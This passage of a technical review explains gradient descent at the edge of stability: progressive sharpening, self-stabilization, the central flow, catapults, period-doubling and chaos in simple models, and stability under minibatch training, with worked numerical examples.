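Here σ₁ measures how strongly the inputs vary along their main direction, and d₁ is the part of the labels along that direction. Replacing d₁² with the squared norm of the full label vector gives an upper bound. For the two-weight network, both bounds equal 2, the value found above.

The proof derives the sharpness of the solution, so sharpness must rise if training starts somewhere flatter. Q increases with the number of examples in the image and speech datasets that Yoo and colleagues examined, which fits the finding that larger datasets produce more sharpening. They report that Q also predicts the amount of sharpening in larger nonlinear networks, though the proof doesn't cover those. The effect of width is less settled. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks under cross-entropy, but Yoo and colleagues found that this may not hold for squared error.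 According to Yoo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already proved that sharpness rises in a two-layer linear network, using the size of the output layer's weights as a stand-in for sharpness. That earlier proof covers only part of training, requires certain conditions, and doesn't give the final sharpness.

Agarwala and colleagues study models without layers, whose output is a quadratic function of the parameters. For a single output with error z, let Jᵢ and ωᵢ be the output's slope and curvature along the i-th direction. Under gradient flow, in suitable units of time, Jᵢ² changes at the rate −2zωᵢJᵢ². The slope therefore becomes steeper where the error and the curvature have opposite signs, and shallower where they have the same sign. With squared error, the sharpness at a solution is the sum of the Jᵢ². If the output depends linearly on the parameters, every ωᵢ is zero and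 the slopes never change. Under one standard way of scaling their weights, extremely wide networks behave almost like these linear models. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' finding that sharpening weakened as they widened their networks.

Agarwala and colleagues prove that a model with two directions, whose output curvatures are 1 and a small negative number −ε, reaches the edge of stability from some starting points and learning rates. The product of the learning rate and the sharpness settles at about 2 − ε/2, slightly below the threshold, whereas in real networks it hovers slightly above. They also analyse large models with random coefficients. At the start of training, the top curvature has an expected rate of change of zero, but its expected acceleration is positive and proportional to the variance of the initial errors. The top curvature can therefore begin to rise without any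 network structure, although this theorem covers only the very start of training.

Sharpness can also rise for reasons other than growing sensitivity. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a tiny classifier increases at every step until it passes 2/η. The proof applies to learning rates of at least 0.9 and needs specially chosen starting points. Sharpness rises because the predictions start out extreme and move towards indecision, where the loss curves most. This is the reverse of what makes sharpness fall late in training under cross-entropy.

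In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) examine when the sharpness rises. They trained three kinds of image classifier with ten optimizers, using batches of 4,096 images instead of the full dataset, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to nearly 1. After adjusting for effective step size, they found that the sharpness curves of different optimizers nearly coincided before the plateau, but each architecture had its own curve. They conclude that the tendency to sharpen comes from the model and its task. This tendency shows up only if the sharpness settles above its initial value. At a large learning rate, 2/η can lie below the initial sharpness, and then the sharpness falls instead.

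That condition is nearly true by definition, since a quantity that ends lower than it began hasn't risen overall. Lee and Lee also found that the sharpness ended below its initial value at the lowest learning rates. But 200,000 plain gradient steps at 10⁻⁷ cover the same training time as two steps at 0.01, so those runs probably stopped during the early dip. Lee and Lee traced the rise in sharpness to the model and the data through experiments, but didn't derive it from either.

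*The Origin of Edge of Stability*, by Elon Litman, claims more: that gradient descent is forced towards 2/η from any starting point. Litman defines an "edge coupling" between two parameter vectors x and y,

L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η)

Setting its gradient in x to zero gives y = x − η∇L(x), so y is the next point after x. If its gradient in y is zero as well, the next step leads back to x, and the pair is either a single fixed point or a two-cycle. The argument for forcing then uses the parabola's formula for the change in the loss, which holds for any smooth loss if r, the average curvature along the step with more weight on the beginning, replaces λ. A step of length s changes the loss by −½s²(2/η − r). Adding up all the steps of a run gives

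average curvature = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in the loss) / (sum of the squared step lengths)

where longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can fall only so far. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the last term vanishes and the average curvature tends to 2/η. In Litman's experiments at four learning rates, it approached that value within 4,000 steps.

The theorem depends mainly on its condition on the step lengths. On the parabola with λ = 10, a run at η = 0.05 from a distance of 1 lowers the loss by 5 in total, and its squared step lengths add up to ⅓. The formula gives an average curvature of 40 − 30 = 10, which is correct but far below the threshold of 40. Any run that settles quickly into a stable minimum can likewise have an average curvature far below the threshold. A network's run avoids this if its sharpness reaches the threshold before the steps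 die away, but that rise in sharpness is what needs explaining. The theorem therefore assumes progressive sharpening, or something else that keeps the steps long. It establishes that, for any smooth loss, a run that keeps taking long steps while its loss stays bounded must have an average curvature near 2/η. Litman acknowledges that the result doesn't predict how long the curvature stays there or how the loss falls during that time.

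## Why does training go on improving at the threshold?

A quadratic approximation treats the curvature as fixed, so it predicts that a run diverges once the sharpness passes 2/η. In the double well, the overshoots stopped growing because the curvature changed along the line of the swings. A network's parameters can also move in many other directions, and the curvature changes along those too. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that growing swings push the parameters sideways, towards places where the loss curves less. They call this feedback self-stabilization, and adding the cubic term of the loss to the approximation is enough to capture it.

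### How the swings lower the sharpness

Take a point w* where the sharpness is exactly 2/η, and let u be the unit vector along the sharpest direction. Two numbers describe a run near this point: x, its displacement from w* along u, and y, its sharpness minus 2/η. The slope along u is about (2/η + y)x, so one step of gradient descent gives

x → x − η(2/η + y)x = −(1 + ηy)x

This is the parabola's rule, except that the curvature can change. The displacement switches sign at every step, growing while y is positive and shrinking while y is negative.

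The change in y depends on the gradient at the displaced point, which is approximately

∇L(w* + xu) ≈ ∇L + (2/η)xu + ½x²∇S

Here ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness at w*. The term with x drives the swings and reverses whenever x does, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. The term with x² comes from the cubic part of the loss, because third derivatives measure how the curvature varies with the parameters. It points the same way at both ends of a swing, so its effects add up. Gradient descent subtracts this term, which moves the parameters toward lower sharpness. Each step on the loss therefore includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx².

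If u and ∇S are perpendicular, the sharpness changes by

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α = −∇L·∇S is the rate of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of ∇S. While the swings are small, the sharpness climbs by ηα per step. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the push from the swings is stronger and the sharpness falls.

### One cycle in numbers

Damian and colleagues give a loss with three parameters that follows these two equations exactly. For η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 10,000, it is

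L(x, v, z) = ½(200 + 100v)x² − ½v − z

The threshold is 200, and the curvature along x is 200 + 100v. Raising v lowers the loss but increases this curvature by 0.5 per step, which acts as progressive sharpening. The parameter z stands for everything else the run can still improve. It rises by 0.01 at every step, and the loss falls by the same amount. A run that starts at x = 0.01 and v = z = 0 goes through this cycle:

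| Step | Size of x | Curvature along x | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 200.0 | curvature is at the threshold |
| 20 | 0.025 | 209.8 | swings grow |
| 33 | 0.112 | 214.2 | curvature peaks |
| 43 | 0.289 | 197.4 | swings peak |
| 51 | 0.099 | 181.4 | curvature reaches its lowest value |
| 60 | 0.017 | 184.5 | swings fade |
| 91 | 0.001 | 199.9 | curvature is back near the threshold |

The curvature stops rising when x passes its balance value, √(2α/β), which is 0.1 here. The swings keep growing for another ten steps because the curvature is still above the threshold of 200. By the time it drops below 200, x is nearly three times its balance value, so the curvature falls well below the threshold. A similar delay makes populations of predators and prey rise and fall in turn. Damian and colleagues show that a change of variables turns a continuous version of their equations into the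 standard predator-prey model.

The loss rises from 0.01 to 7.8 at step 43, then falls to −0.91 by step 91. (This toy loss has no lowest value, so only the change matters.) The spike comes entirely from the swings and disappears with them. Meanwhile, z improves at every step, so the loss ends lower than it began.

If the run starts at x = 0.1 with a curvature of exactly 200, x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 and the curvature stays at 200. Other runs keep cycling because the simplified equations don't pull them towards this balance. In Damian and colleagues' experiments on networks, however, the swings settled at the balance after a few cycles. This is probably because a network's loss also curves upwards along directions in which the sharpness changes, so later steps partly undo each sideways push and damp the cycles.

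### Gradient descent with a limit on sharpness

At the balance, the swings cancel the part of each step that would raise the sharpness and leave the rest unchanged. Damian and colleagues compare gradient descent with a constrained version, which takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the slope along u is zero. They prove that the distance between the two runs stays comparable to the size of the swings, and that the loss of the real run is higher by about x²/η. The loss of the constrained run falls at every step, so as long as the swings stay bounded, this fall eventually outweighs the loss they add. The constraint blocks movement only along u and ∇S, and a large η speeds up progress along the other directions, which helps to explain why large learning rates train faster.

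The proof covers a number of steps of order 1/(η√α), which is comparable to the length of one cycle. It also requires several conditions:

- The loss must keep pushing the sharpness up, so α must stay positive.
- Only one eigenvalue may reach the threshold.
- The gradients of the loss and the sharpness must not be nearly perpendicular.
- The third derivatives must not change too quickly, and the curvature in the other directions must not be too extreme.

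Damian and colleagues checked the conditions numerically on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and on a small transformer, using CIFAR-10 images and sentences from film reviews. They stopped each run when its second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η, so the condition on a single eigenvalue held by design. The limit on the third derivatives often did not hold for the residual network and for the logistic loss. When they added the measured shape of the loss along u to their equations, the equations tracked the real run in every setting they tried.

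The extension also explains why the plateau under cross-entropy lies slightly above 2/η. When the swings are steady, the curvature averages 2/η over each swing. If the loss rises faster than a parabola on both sides of the valley, the curvature is higher at the ends of the swing than in the middle. The iterates are at the ends, so the sharpness measured there exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues found that the loss usually rose more slowly than a parabola when a run first reached the threshold, and faster later on.

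### The central flow

A simpler way to describe the long-run path is to average out the swings. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, treat each iterate as a slowly moving centre plus a swing x along u. The average of x is zero, but the average of x² is a positive number σ². Averaging the expansion of the gradient removes the term with x and leaves the term with x². The centre then follows a smooth path, the central flow:

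dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where one unit of time corresponds to one step. This is gradient flow with an added push against sharpness. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at 2/η, and it is 2α/β, the same balance as before. If the sharpness is below the threshold, or would fall without help, σ² is zero and the path follows gradient flow again.

Along this path at the threshold, the loss changes at the rate

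dL/dt = −η(|∇L|² − α²/β)

The bracket is the squared length of the part of ∇L that is perpendicular to ∇S. It can't be negative, so the loss never rises. In the three-parameter example, the bracket is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 on the valley floor, so the loss falls by 0.01 per step, which is exactly the contribution of z. Without the limit on sharpness, it would fall a quarter faster at that point. A larger learning rate makes the centre move faster but shrinks the region in which it can move.

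When several eigenvalues reach the threshold, the central flow needs a covariance matrix in place of σ², which describes how large the swings are along each unstable direction and how they vary together. Cohen and colleagues find this matrix by solving an optimization problem at every point on the path, under the constraint that none of these eigenvalues rises past 2/η.

They tested the central flow on six architectures, including a vision transformer, a language-style transformer and an LSTM (an older sequence model). They used a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task, and trained each network with squared error and with cross-entropy. The central flow generally stayed close to the real run, while gradient flow moved away from it. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs. In a vision transformer trained at η = 0.01, the sharpness reached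 the threshold of 2/η = 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. Later, when three directions were unstable, the swings looked erratic, but their average squared size in each direction still matched the prediction.

The central flow's predictions got worse as the learning rate increased. They were also less accurate after very large spikes, in networks whose activation functions have a kink, and often under cross-entropy. At very large learning rates, some real runs diverged partway through training, which never happens under the central flow. It can't predict this divergence because Cohen and colleagues assumed, based on experiments, that the sharpness stays near 2/η, and then calculated the swings needed to keep it there. It therefore predicts where a run goes if self-stabilization works, but not whether it will work. Its derivation is also informal,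 and it takes so much computation that they could test it only on small networks.

### How the swings begin

The central flow stops the sharpness as soon as it reaches 2/η. In a real run the swings need time to grow, so the sharpness overshoots the threshold first. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, keeps this delay by giving the swings their own equation:

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

where S is the sharpness at the centre, and one step of gradient descent lasts for a time η. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, while the direction of the swing turns towards the sharpest direction. Nothing in these equations fixes the sharpness at 2/η. It returns there through self-stabilization, after an overshoot and a series of shrinking oscillations like those of a real network.

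Marion tested Edge Flow on four kinds of image classifier with two losses, each trained on a small subset of CIFAR-10. On one convolutional network, Marion also ran the central flow. The two flows predicted nearly the same loss and stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent. Edge Flow therefore improves on the central flow mainly in describing how the swings begin, rather than where training goes in the long run. It is also simpler to compute, since each simulation step takes two gradients and one Hessian-vector product.

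The first large spike in the loss may be partly avoidable. On a small network trained on 400 images, Marion simulated the motion of the centre with eight short steps for each step of gradient descent. The spike disappeared, but the sharpness still settled near the threshold. Starting with larger swings also reduced the spike, because self-stabilization began sooner. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the sharpest direction could make large training runs more stable, but has not tested this at that scale.

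### The catapult: a single burst

If the learning rate is high enough, the sharpness exceeds 2/η from the first step. Damian and colleagues credit Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) with the observation that such a run can "catapult" into a flatter region and then converge. (Chen and colleagues use the same name for a range of learning rates in the double well.)

Without progressive sharpening, α is zero in the equations for x and y, so the sharpness can only fall and there is only one burst. If x and y change little per step apart from the sign of x, then y² + βx²/2 stays nearly constant. A run that starts with tiny swings and a sharpness slightly above the threshold must therefore end about equally far below it. A later section gives the exact law for a product of two weights.

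Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, use the loss L(a, b) = e^(−a)b² as an example. Its valley floor is the line b = 0, and the curvature across the valley is 2e^(−a), so the valley becomes flatter as a increases. Gradient descent gives

a → a + ηe^(−a)b²

b → b(1 − 2ηe^(−a))

At η = 1 the curvature threshold is 2. A run that starts at a = −0.2 and b = 0.1 begins where the curvature across the floor is 2.44, so b alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. The loss rises from 0.012 to 0.12 at step 4. The growing b² also pushes a upwards, which lowers the curvature to below 2 by step 5. The swings in b then die out. By step 9 the loss is about 0.001, and the curvature settles at about 1.46. Gradient flow from the same start would reach the floor where the curvature is still 2.44.

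Cohen and colleagues note that training at the edge of stability resembles a series of catapults when only one eigenvalue is unstable. Progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again after each one. Catapults may also explain why warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, helps. If the sharpness starts far above 2/η, the run may diverge before the swings can lower the sharpness. Damian and colleagues suggest that raising the learning rate gradually reduces the sharpness in a series of small, safe steps.

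### Logistic regression on separable data

Large steps provably help in logistic regression on separable data, where a straight boundary can put every example on the correct side. The loss of each example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. Once the boundary separates the classes, enlarging the weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. The curvature falls to zero as the margins grow, so the instability is temporary. On non-separable data, a run can instead settle into a lasting cycle.

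Suppose a model with weights p and q is trained on two examples from opposite classes, at (1, 5) and (−1, 5). The margins are p + 5q and p − 5q, so a good solution has a large p and a small q. At p = q = 0, the curvature along q is 6.25, which puts the threshold at η = 0.32. Training starts at p = 0 and q = 0.1, where the loss is 0.72. At η = 0.3, the loss falls to 0.25 after 12 steps. At η = 2, the loss first rises to 8.6 and stays above 1 until step 10, but by step 12 it is 0.00002. The run at η = 0.3 would take about 190,000 steps to reach that loss.

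The swings cause this speed-up. While q overshoots, the model misclassifies one of the examples, and the gradient from a badly misclassified example stays large. Part of that gradient increases p, which grows by about 1 per step and reaches 11 by step 12. In the slower run, the model soon classifies both examples correctly, so the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−p) and p grows only logarithmically.

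According to Tarmoun and colleagues, Wu and colleagues had proved that large steps make the loss fall faster in logistic regression. The weights still approach the max-margin direction, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. For data made of mirrored pairs like the two examples above, Tarmoun and colleagues connect this speed to self-stabilization. They prove that in the unstable phase the equivalent of p grows at least linearly, while the sharpness across the valley falls exponentially. After that phase, it grows at least logarithmically and the sharpness falls at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Their proof requires the swings to stay much smaller than in the run at η = 2, so it covers only moderately large steps.

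Large steps can also have a lasting effect on the classifier. If the examples nearest the boundary don't constrain every direction, some of the error that built up during the unstable phase can remain after any finite number of steps. In one of Tarmoun and colleagues' simulations, larger steps left the weights further from the max-margin direction, but this difference wasn't visible in the loss.

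### Is the motion regular, cyclic or chaotic?

Damian and colleagues describe gradient descent at the edge of stability as "far from being chaotic", because a cubic approximation captures its motion. Other researchers explain the same regime through two-cycles. The two descriptions agree when one direction, u, is unstable and the swings along it have settled to a steady size. The weights then alternate between two positions along u while training continues in the other directions.

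*Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) shows how a two-cycle can shrink until the run converges. It studies losses of the form l(ab), where a and b are weights and l is a function of their product. At its minimum, l must satisfy 3(l‴)² > l″l⁗, the condition for a stable two-cycle in one dimension. The product ab then quickly approaches the two-cycle that l would have at a learning rate of η(a² + b²). As ab alternates, a² + b² slowly falls, which lowers this effective learning rate and draws the two points together until the run converges to a minimum with sharpness just below the threshold 2/η. If l is the double well, Gan's formula gives a final sharpness of about 2/η − η/2, or 19.95 at η = 0.1.

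A two-cycle can last when there is only one parameter, because the run can't move to a flatter part of the valley. A second parameter lets the run move there, so the cycle is temporary. Gan's proof applies when the learning rate is small and the run starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. Gan also measured a many-parameter version of the condition on a tanh network, and it held while the sharpness oscillated around 2/η. This is consistent with the theory, but the proof doesn't extend to such networks.

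The claim that the motion is far from chaotic holds best while only one eigenvalue is unstable. Even then, the timing of the bursts is sensitive to small changes. In the three-parameter example, x shrank to about 0.001 between bursts, and its exact size determined when the next burst came. Damian and colleagues switched to higher numerical precision at this stage to keep rounding errors from building up.

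In their own experiments, the motion looked much more chaotic once several eigenvalues were unstable. Cohen and colleagues consider this the more common situation and describe the motion as often chaotic, though irregular swings alone don't establish chaos in the strict sense. In their vision transformer, the stage with a single unstable direction lasted only about 700 steps. The central flow remained accurate after that, so the average path of a run can be predictable even when its individual steps are not.

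## Do networks go on to period doubling and chaos?

A two-cycle can last and then double its period only if something stops the run from escaping to a flatter minimum. The simplest case is a model whose solutions are all equally sharp.

### Quadratic regression

Chen and colleagues study models of this kind. One is phase retrieval, the task of recovering a signal w from measurements of (X·w)², where X is a known vector. For one measurement y, the loss is ½((X·w)² − y)². Every w that fits the measurement has the same sharpness, 4‖X‖²y, so gradient descent has no flatter solution to move to.

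Let e be the error, (X·w)² − y. A step of gradient descent multiplies X·w by 1 − 2η‖X‖²e. Writing z = 2η‖X‖²e and a = 2η‖X‖²y, and squaring, gives

z + a → (z + a)(1 − z)²

This one rule determines the error at every step, even when the signal has thousands of components. It is the double well's map in another coordinate, with a in place of η. Chen and colleagues divide its behaviour into five phases: monotonic for a up to 0.828, catapult from there up to 1, then periodic, then chaotic, and divergent above 2.

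They do not calculate the boundary between the periodic and chaotic phases. Chaos in Li and Yorke's sense requires a three-cycle, and three-cycles appear only at values of a well above 1.302, where the doublings end. They conjecture that the boundary is the smallest a at which the map's turning point lies on a three-cycle, which is about 1.453. If that is right, their periodic phase includes values of a between 1.302 and 1.453 at which typical runs are irregular.

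The result extends to several measurements if their vectors are orthogonal, because correcting one error then doesn't change the others. Each measurement follows the same map separately, with its own a proportional to y‖X‖². Suppose three orthogonal vectors have the same length and their measurements are 1, 1.5 and 3. If the learning rate makes the largest a equal to 1.2, the other two are 0.4 and 0.6. Gradient descent then fits the first two measurements exactly but alternates forever on the third, so the loss never reaches zero.

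The same reduction works for a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs, if the output weights stay fixed and the training inputs are orthogonal. Chen and colleagues trained such networks with 100 inputs and 5, 10 or 25 hidden units on 80 examples. The labels came from a random network of the same kind, with added noise in some experiments. Learning rates that put the largest a between 0.3 and 1.8 produced all four non-divergent phases. Simulations with non-orthogonal inputs showed similar phases, but the errors then interact and the theorem doesn't apply.

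### When both layers learn

Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, analyse a two-layer linear network that trains both layers on a single example. Its solutions differ in sharpness, so the run can look for a flatter one. Take an input x of length 1 and a positive target y. The first layer turns x into a list of hidden signals h, and the output is v·h/√N, where v holds the output weights and N is a number called the effective width. The flattest solution has v = h and a sharpness of 2y/√N. All the others are sharper, so no solution is stable once η exceeds

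η_c = √N / y

Below η_c, a run that doesn't diverge ends at a stable solution. Above η_c, the run still moves towards the flattest solution. If e is the error in the output, each step multiplies the difference v − h by 1 + ηe/√N and the sum v + h by 1 − ηe/√N. On the two-cycle at η = 1.1η_c, the difference shrinks by 20% every two steps. Once the two layers match, the error follows the same cubic map as in phase retrieval, with a = η/η_c.

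For y = 2 and N = 1, the two-cycle begins at the critical learning rate of 0.5, the four-cycle begins at 0.618, and the doublings end at 0.651. Kalra and colleagues simulated the whole model and found this cascade. Their runs diverged above about 0.8, although the cubic map alone stays bounded up to 1.

The effective width N depends on how the network scales its weights. Under common scalings, N equals the number of hidden units, so η_c grows with the square root of the width. With 512 units, y = 2 and initial weights of unit variance, η_c is 11.3, but training already diverges at a learning rate of about 2. Under the maximal update parameterization (μP), a scaling designed to let very wide networks keep learning new features, N is 1 at every width. Agarwala and colleagues had concluded that the model doesn't reach the edge of stability, but according to Kalra and colleagues, that conclusion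 holds only for the scaling used in the earlier study.

The model therefore predicts that small initial weights, μP-like scaling and large learning rates all make the edge of stability more likely. Kalra and colleagues confirmed this in three-layer networks trained for 10,000 steps on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks used ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. In a four-layer network with standard scaling and larger initial weights, the sharpness stayed below 2/η even after the loss fell below 0.00001. These experiments support the model's account of when training reaches the threshold, but they don't test its predictions above the threshold.

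### A separate threshold for each direction

A linear network with several outputs has to learn a matrix. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a singular value s that measures how strongly it stretches inputs along that direction. Hofmann shows that if the layers start out aligned with these directions, they stay aligned, and each direction trains as if the others weren't there. With L layers, the flattest solution for a direction loses its stability at

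η = 2 / (L·s^(2 − 2/L))

For two layers, the threshold learning rate is 1/s. Stronger directions have lower thresholds, so they begin to oscillate first as the learning rate rises. Hofmann calls these thresholds a ladder of spectral edges.

With two layers and singular values of 4 and 2, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5. At η = 0.28, the first direction alternates between strengths of 5.04 and 2.53 instead of settling at 4. The second converges to 2, with each step reducing its error to 12% of its previous size. The loss can therefore keep falling while the sharpness oscillates around 2/η, until the only remaining loss comes from the steady oscillation of the first direction. Hofmann cautions that this doesn't explain progressive sharpening in real networks, because the sharpness here rises only while the strongest direction is growing. He credits earlier experiments on deep linear networks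 with finding that the leading directions oscillate first and can go on to period doubling or chaos.

In this example, 0.28 is also the learning rate at which the slower of the two directions settles fastest. The best rate below both thresholds is 1/6, which only shrinks each error to a third of its size per step. But at 0.28 the first direction settles into a cycle instead of reaching the right answer, so training would need a lower learning rate at the end to remove the remaining error.

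The directions stay independent only if their singular values are far enough apart. For two layers, with the first direction on its two-cycle and the second converged, Hofmann proves that small misalignments die out exactly when η(s₁ + s₂) < 2. At η = 0.28, singular values of 4 and 2 satisfy this condition, since η(s₁ + s₂) is 1.68. With 4 and 3.5 it is 2.1, so the alignment breaks down, even though the second direction would converge on its own. In Hofmann's simulations beyond this limit, the layers remained misaligned and kept oscillating, and the loss didn't reach zero.

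### Why very deep chains stay bounded

Depth changes what happens when a step badly overshoots. In Hofmann's chains of 2n equal weights with a target output of 1, let c be the rescaled learning rate, which puts the first threshold at c = 1. If the current output is u, each step multiplies every weight by approximately 1 − (c/n)u(u − 1). The output contains 2n such factors. As n grows, their product tends to an exponential, just as interest compounded more and more often does:

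u → u·e^(2cu(1 − u))

This resembles the Ricker map, which biologists use to model fish populations that crash after growing too large. The first factor u makes the output grow, but when u is well above 1, the exponential makes the next output tiny. At c = 1.5, an output of 2 falls to 0.005 in one step. It then takes about 70 steps to climb back to 0.5, because growth is very slow when u is near zero. An overshoot that would make a shallow chain diverge therefore sends an infinitely deep one to a long plateau. Chains of finite depth can still diverge, but deeper chains do so only from more extreme outputs.

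### Cycles that coexist with a stable solution

In the cubic map, a stable cycle exists only after the solution loses its stability. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* proved that logistic regression on non-separable data can have a stable cycle while the solution is still stable, which can be illustrated with a single outlier.

Suppose a model has one weight w and 1,001 examples, all from the positive class. A thousand of them have input 1, which favours a positive w, and one has input −400, which favours a negative w. Divide the total loss by 1,000. Except very close to w = 0, its slope is

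- −1/(1 + e^w) when w is negative, because the model then classifies the outlier correctly and the outlier has almost no effect;
- 0.4 − 1/(1 + e^w) when w is positive, because the outlier then pulls w down with a constant force.

The minimum is at w = 0.405, where the curvature is 0.24 and the threshold is η = 8.33. At η = 8 the minimum is stable, and a run that starts at 0.5 converges to it. A run that starts at 1 instead settles into a cycle through −0.03, 4.03 and 0.97. At −0.03, the thousand ordinary examples push w up by about 4. The outlier then outweighs them and brings w back to −0.03 in two steps. This cycle is also stable, because a small deviation from it shrinks by about half every three steps.

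The curvature at the minimum does not indicate this cycle, because the sharp bend in the loss that sustains it is away from the minimum, at w = 0.

### Chaos that behaves like noise

Kalra and colleagues credit Kong and Tao's *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) with first showing that gradient descent at large learning rates can become chaotic and converge to a probability distribution instead of a minimum. If a million such runs started from slightly different points, each would keep moving, but the share of runs in any given region would eventually stop changing.

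Kong and Tao's example is the broad bowl with a fine ripple. If ε sets the scale of the ripple, its small wells have curvature 1/ε. The central well therefore loses stability at η = 2ε, and chaos begins at about 3.5ε. The ripple's height is also proportional to ε, so a finer ripple is harder to see in a plot of the loss but causes chaos at a smaller learning rate. Gradient descent responds to the ripple's slope, which doesn't shrink with ε.

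When the steps are much longer than the ripple's wavelength, each one lands at an essentially arbitrary point on the ripple. The ripple's slope then acts like a random push to the left or right, while the bowl pulls the run back towards the centre. The run behaves much like noisy gradient descent on the smooth bowl, although the update is deterministic.

Chen and colleagues use this similarity to steady their networks' predictions. They average the predictions made at every step so far, which estimates the average over the distribution. This smoothed the test loss in the chaotic phase. The method takes a lot of computation, however, because each new prediction requires running the network once for every stored step.

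### What nonlinear networks have shown

To look for the cascade in larger networks, Kalra and colleagues trained each network at many learning rates and plotted the sharpness values from late in training against η. A cycle appears in the plot as a few separate points, while irregular motion appears as a filled band. All these runs used full-batch gradient descent and squared error.

| Network | Training data | Sharpness late in training |
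|---|---|---|
| 2-layer linear | 5,000 random inputs with random labels | period-doubling cascade |
| 2-layer linear | random inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others | filled bands |
| 2-layer linear | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | filled bands |
| 4-layer linear | 5,000 random inputs labelled by a trained image classifier | period-doubling cascade |
| 4-layer ReLU | the same inputs and labels | filled bands |
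| 4-layer ReLU | 5,000 images of digits, clothing or CIFAR-10 objects | filled bands |
| 5-layer convolutional and 18-layer ResNet | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | filled bands |

Only linear networks showed a clear period-doubling cascade. According to the paper's introduction, "real architectures" trained on synthetic data show a cascade, but the nonlinear networks in these experiments didn't. Using uneven inputs in a linear network was enough to remove the cascade, and so was using ReLU units, even with random inputs.

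A plausible explanation for the effect of the inputs is how evenly they vary across directions. Random inputs vary about equally in every direction, so a linear network with one output effectively has only one direction to learn. Hofmann proves that, in a small model of this case, the two-cycle is stable and has the same range as the double well's. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, so the network has many directions with different curvatures, and these can interact.

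The filled bands don't necessarily mean chaos. In the networks trained on images, the sharpness drifted slowly over many steps while also changing from step to step. At higher learning rates, rapid oscillations like those of a period-doubling cascade grew stronger, and Kalra and colleagues call these a remnant of the cascade. They also note that they measured only the largest eigenvalue. If several directions are unstable and each follows its own regular cycle, the largest eigenvalue can still look irregular.

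Nonlinear units can also change which solutions are available. For one tanh unit followed by one output weight, Hofmann finds that the flattest solution has a curvature of 0.828, so at least one solution is stable for η below 2.41. In the simple models, the cascade occurs when every solution within reach is too sharp to be stable. This may seldom happen in large networks, because they have many more solutions and self-stabilization moves them towards flatter regions.

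ReLU units can stop the sequence in another way. Hofmann replaces the tanh unit with a ReLU and starts both weights at the same positive value, so that they follow the double well's map. Up to η = 1.598, the weights stay positive and the run can go through the cascade as before. Above that value, a step can make the ReLU's weight negative. The unit then outputs zero and its gradient vanishes, so the network permanently stops learning, whereas the double well's run would wander between both wells.

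Even where a full cascade exists, slight noise hides most of it. Hofmann cites the classical result that seeing each further doubling requires about 6.6 times less noise. An experiment that shows a two-cycle and perhaps a four-cycle, followed by a blur, could therefore be consistent with a complete cascade.

The Lyapunov exponent is a more direct test for chaos than the sharpness. Chen and colleagues plot it for the cubic map, where it needs only one derivative per step. For a network, a program can start with a tiny difference d between two copies of the parameters. Each step changes it to

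d → d − ηHd

where H is the Hessian at the current parameters. The program rescales d after every step and averages the logarithm of its growth. This uses the same Hessian-vector products as a measurement of the sharpness.

A positive result over a short stretch of training doesn't prove chaos. Where the loss curves downwards, nearby runs separate at any learning rate. With a curvature of −5 and η = 0.01, a difference between runs grows by 5% per step, so a difference of one part in ten billion reaches full size in about 470 steps. This separation isn't chaotic, because the runs have only moved away from the same ridge.

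A sharpness slightly above 2/η doesn't prove chaos either. If self-stabilization keeps the swings from vanishing or growing without limit, the logarithms of their growth factors must average to zero over a long run. Evidence for chaos would require a run that stays bounded, no longer drifts, and has a Lyapunov exponent that remains positive as the measurement gets longer.

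## Does the threshold govern minibatch training, Adam and language models?

Large networks are rarely trained on the full dataset at every step, because each gradient would take too long to compute. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. Each minibatch has its own loss, gradient and Hessian, so the map changes from step to step. Most language models are also trained with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient before taking the step. Both changes affect which quantity has to stay below the threshold.

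### Stability when batches differ

Suppose half the batches give a parabola with curvature 5 and the other half give one with curvature 15, all with the same minimum. The average curvature is 10, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.2. At η = 0.18, SGD multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.1 or by −1.7, depending on the batch. The squares of these factors average 1.45, so the mean squared distance grows by 45% per step. It shrinks only if

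η < 2 × (average curvature) / (average of the squared curvature)

which gives a limit of 0.16 here. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, base their definition of the edge on the many-parameter version of this condition. Stability then depends on how the Hessian varies between batches as well as on its mean.

A typical run at 0.18 still converges, because one flat batch more than undoes four sharp ones. The mean square grows because of rare streaks of sharp batches. Five in a row multiply the distance by 14.

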